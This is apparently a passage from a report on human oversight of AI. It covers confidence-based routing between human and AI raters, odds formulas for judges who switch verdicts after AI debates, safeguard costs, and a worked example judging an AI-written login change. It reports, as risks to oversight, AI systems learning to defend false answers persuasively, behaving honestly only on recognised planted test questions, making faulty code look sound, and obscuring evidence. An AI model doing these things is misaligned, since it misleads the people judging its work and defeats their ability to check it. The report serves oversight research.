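Confidence can also determine whether a person or an AI system judges a question. In a 2024 blog post, also called *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two ways of combining them. In hybridization, people and an AI rater judge separately, and a rule determines whose answer to use. In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person judge.

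Jain and colleagues tested both on 1,918 sentences, some accurate and some inaccurate, written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations and rated each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common rating as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

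People did better, however, on the 280 sentences for which the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower.

| Who rates the 280 unsure sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People shown the AI's search results and quotations, by majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The improvement over the AI rater alone follows from a simple formula:

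gain = share of questions sent to people × (their accuracy on those questions − the AI's accuracy on them)

For people without help, this is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. Both gains in the table are statistically significant, but they may be somewhat inflated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold for its near-best accuracy on these same sentences. The workers with quotations also took part later than those without, so some of them had more practice.

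Practice made a large difference. In a later round, workers from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the unsure sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, ratings and confidence lowered it. Routing still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

The kind of help also mattered. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions, each with its own group of workers. Only the search results with selected quotations clearly raised individual accuracy on the unsure sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's own rating was right, people with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without it. When the AI's rating was wrong, the help did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without it. Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but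 made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A short debate, which presented a case for each rating, had no clear effect in either situation. In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers explains that researchers should separate the two situations because an overall gain can hide that people do worse whenever the assistant is wrong.

Routing has done less well on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The language model GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The researchers compared several routing rules:

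- use the human answer whenever the AI's confidence is below a threshold
- also require the people's confidence to be above a threshold of its own
- use the human answer only if the AI's confidence is both below the threshold and no higher than the people's

The best result was 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On the deception tests, confidence did not distinguish correct from incorrect answers at all.

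Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement but could not achieve it. On their 3,957 safety-related questions, a router that always picked a right answer when either the human or the AI had one would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human group, routing was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source, even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. Combining human and AI confidence in a statistical model did not consistently beat taking the more confident answer.

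People who saw a list of three candidate answers from an AI model caught fewer of its errors, as did people given the form of AI help described earlier. On one deception test, when the model had ranked a wrong candidate first, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they could not see the ranking.

Routing by confidence, which sends people only the questions the AI rater is unsure about, has worked well in tests on fact-checking and poorly in tests elsewhere. A developer should use it only where planted questions show that people beat the AI rater on the questions it is unsure about. It also needs a random audit of the AI's confident answers, which no person would otherwise see. Researchers behind the DeepMind work have since left to found a nonprofit, whose goal for its first six months is better judges, according to its launch post, *Sampura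 Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*.

### How much a changed verdict should count

A debate can give a developer two verdicts from each judge, and a change between them is evidence about the answer. The strength of this evidence depends on the share of first verdicts that are right (a), the correction rate (c) and the misleading rate (m).

Take a judge who first chose Y and then switched to X. If X is right, the judge started out wrong and then corrected the mistake, which has a probability of (1 − a)c. If Y is right, the judge started out right and the arguments were misleading, which has a probability of am. Dividing one by the other gives the odds on X:

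odds on the new answer after a switch = ((1 − a)/a) × (c/m)

The same steps for a judge who held firm give

odds on the kept answer = (a/(1 − a)) × ((1 − m)/(1 − c))

Suppose c is 0.40 and m is 0.15. A switch multiplies the odds on the new answer by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7. Holding firm multiplies the odds on the kept answer by 0.85/0.60, or about 1.4. A switch is the stronger signal because most judges hold firm whether they are right or wrong.

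The first verdict is also evidence. If 60% of first verdicts are right, a first verdict for Y gives odds of 1.5 on Y. If the judge later switches, the first verdict counts against the new answer, so the odds on that answer are 2.7/1.5, or 1.8. If the judge holds firm, the first verdict and the refusal to change both support Y, so the odds on Y are 1.5 × 1.4, or 2.1.

If training then makes the AI system better at defending false answers and m rises to 0.35, a switch multiplies the odds on the new answer by only 1.14, which is not enough to outweigh the first verdict. Together, the judge's two verdicts multiply those odds by 0.76, so they count slightly against the new answer. With these values of a and c, the two verdicts cancel out when m is 0.27, which is also the point at which the arguments stop raising the judges' accuracy.

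The debate trials allow a check on these figures. On questions with known answers, the total odds after a switch equal the number of switches that ended right divided by the number that ended wrong.

| | a | c | m | Odds on the new answer after a switch | Odds on the kept answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example before training | 60% | 40% | 15% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Example after training | 60% | 40% | 35% | 0.76 | 1.6 |
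| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 debates | 63% | 45% | 15% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 consultancy | 61% | 46% | 31% | 0.93 | 2.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, all technology debates | 48% | 35% | 16% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

In the consultancy trial, a switch was already worth slightly less than nothing, without any training against the judges.

The formulas rest on several assumptions:

- There are two possible answers, equally likely before anyone judges.
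- The three rates are the same whichever answer is right. If judges are easier to talk into rejecting a program than into approving it, each direction needs its own rates.
- Rates from the planted questions also hold for the real ones, which requires equally hard questions and equally skilled debaters.
- The odds from several judges can be multiplied only if the judges err independently.
- The question has a right answer. A critic who replied to Bridgers and colleagues' post argued that this breaks down for human values, because people's conclusions shift with what they have read and how someone frames the argument.

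The mathematics follows from these assumptions, and researchers have measured the rates. Using the odds to weight a panel's verdicts is only proposed.

These odds apply whatever made the judge switch. A comparison group that answers twice without reading the arguments shows how much of the switching the arguments caused. If 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones change in that group, and 40% and 15% change among judges who read the arguments, then the arguments account for about half of the corrections and a third of the changes from right to wrong.

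A judge's switch and second confidence rating both reflect the same reading of the arguments, so multiplying the odds from each would count some evidence twice. The developer can instead sort planted verdicts into groups, such as confident switches and unsure switches, and calculate the share that are right in each group. This takes many more planted verdicts.

### What each safeguard costs and how it can fail

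Changed verdicts can be identified only if judges record a first verdict before seeing the arguments. Recording one also made the trainee teachers in Yan's study harder to mislead. Shi and colleagues suggest this safeguard for overseeing AI but did not try it, so it is only partly tested. It takes extra time on every question, may make some judges reluctant to accept a correction, and cannot protect a judge who has no basis for a first answer. A developer could ask only half of the judges for a first verdict and compare the final accuracy of the two halves.

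The developer measures the rates by mixing in questions with known answers and randomly choosing which copy of the AI system defends the right answer. Any other advantage should go equally often to the right and the wrong answer, as the persuasive rewriting did in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates.

With 250 planted verdicts, of which 150 start out right, the standard error is about five percentage points for a correction rate of 40% and three for a misleading rate of 15%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a rise in the misleading rate from 15% to 35%, but not to set the weights precisely, because the odds of 1.8 after a switch could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0. Repeated verdicts by the same judge or on the same question widen that range further. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes with one main debate, and at that price 250 verdicts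 would cost $1,125.

Debate trials have measured both rates in much this way, but using them to set weights during training has only been proposed. The method fails if the planted questions are easier than the real ones, or if the AI system can recognise them and argues more honestly when it does. It can also confuse two kinds of failure, a check that passes a false claim and a person who carries out the check wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a separate limit on how often each happens. If the check misses 20% of false claims and people carry it out wrongly 10% of the time, at most 30% of false claims get through one round. Better training for judges would reduce only the 10%.

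Swapping the speaking order for half of the judges requires nothing extra when a panel already has several members. In Liu and colleagues' debates, judges chose the rewritten side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Some of that gap may come from differences between the stories, which swapping would have ruled out. Swapping stops one side from gaining overall, but each judge may still lean towards the first speaker, which makes every verdict less informative. Like swapping, equal length limits have been partly tested. They stop a side from winning by saying more, but may cut off an honest explanation of a subtle error.

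Fresh judges who see only the evidence can test whether a particular change of mind was a correction. If a rebuttal won judges over by pointing to a real flaw, new people who read the relevant passage or test result without the rebuttal should tend to see the flaw too. If they don't, the rebuttal's wording may have persuaded the original judges. The evidence-only help in Jain and colleagues' study gives this some support, but nobody has yet used fresh judges to check changed verdicts. The test requires new people each time and someone to choose the evidence. That choice matters because, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Non-experts also can't understand some flaws without an explanation, so fresh judges may reject a sound correction.

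Collecting independent votes before any discussion takes little effort and has been partly tested. It keeps one persuasive judge from swaying the rest, but it cannot remove mistakes that all of them picked up from the same debate. It also stops a judge who has found an error from proving it to the others before they vote. A developer can hold the discussion after the vote and, under an exception that has only been proposed, reopen the verdict only if somebody names an error that a person or a program can check.

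All the rates need remeasuring after each round of training. Wen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison shows how much they can change, and Jain and colleagues' data on workers show that the judges change as well as the AI system. Each round needs new planted questions, because judges may remember the old ones. The developer must keep these questions out of training, or the AI system could learn to behave well only on them. Even then, a system can find a new trick between two measurements. Remeasuring has been partly tested, but resetting the weights each time has only been proposed.

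### One case from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an AI-written change to a login system is safe. An AI rater rates it safe with 58% confidence. On planted questions, people have done better than this rater whenever its confidence was below 62%, so the question goes to five judges. As in the earlier example, the developer will accept an answer that is at least 80% likely to be right and will otherwise pay for an expert.

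Five judges each read the code alone and record a verdict and a probability. Three say "safe" and two say "unsafe". They then read a debate that gives both sides equal length, with the order of the sides swapped for some judges. They vote again before talking to one another, and two of the three who said "safe" switch, making the count four to one for "unsafe".

The developer has 250 recent planted verdicts, with a at 60%, c at 40% and m at 15%. Second verdicts given at high confidence were right 68% of the time and the others 66%. This gap could easily be chance, so the developer gives confidence no weight here. Each of the two switches gives odds of 1.8 on "unsafe". Two judges held firm on "unsafe" and one on "safe", which leaves a net factor of 2.1. Multiplying all three numbers gives odds of 6.7, or a probability of 87%. The judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of 0.2,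 so the five judges are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, which lowers the probability to 74%.

Because 74% is below the threshold, the developer shows three new judges the relevant code and a test log, but not the debate. Judges who see only this evidence are right 70% of the time on planted questions of this kind. All three say "unsafe". The table treats the eight judges as a single panel with the same correlation. It also repeats the calculation for a misleading rate that has risen to 35% after training.

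| Probability of "unsafe" | m = 15% | m = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges, if independent | 87% | 49% |
| Five judges, allowing for shared errors | 74% | 49% |
| With three new judges, allowing for shared errors | 86% | 74% |
| Decision | Accept "unsafe" | Send to an expert |

The votes are identical in both columns. With the higher misleading rate, a four-to-one majority for "unsafe" leaves "safe" and "unsafe" about equally likely, because two of the four judges switched to that verdict. Second verdicts would then be right 55% of the time, and someone who looked only at them would put the probability of "unsafe" at 65% before allowing for shared errors.

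The second column assumes, perhaps too generously, that training has not affected the new judges, who never saw the debate. If the system that wrote the code has learned to make faulty programs look sound, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did, the new judges' 70% needs remeasuring too.

In that second scenario, the expert tries to log in without a valid password and succeeds, so the two judges who switched were right. The developer corrects the recorded verdict but leaves the case out of the estimates of c and m, because only cases that left the panel unsure reach the expert, and rates calculated from them would not describe the judges' work as a whole.
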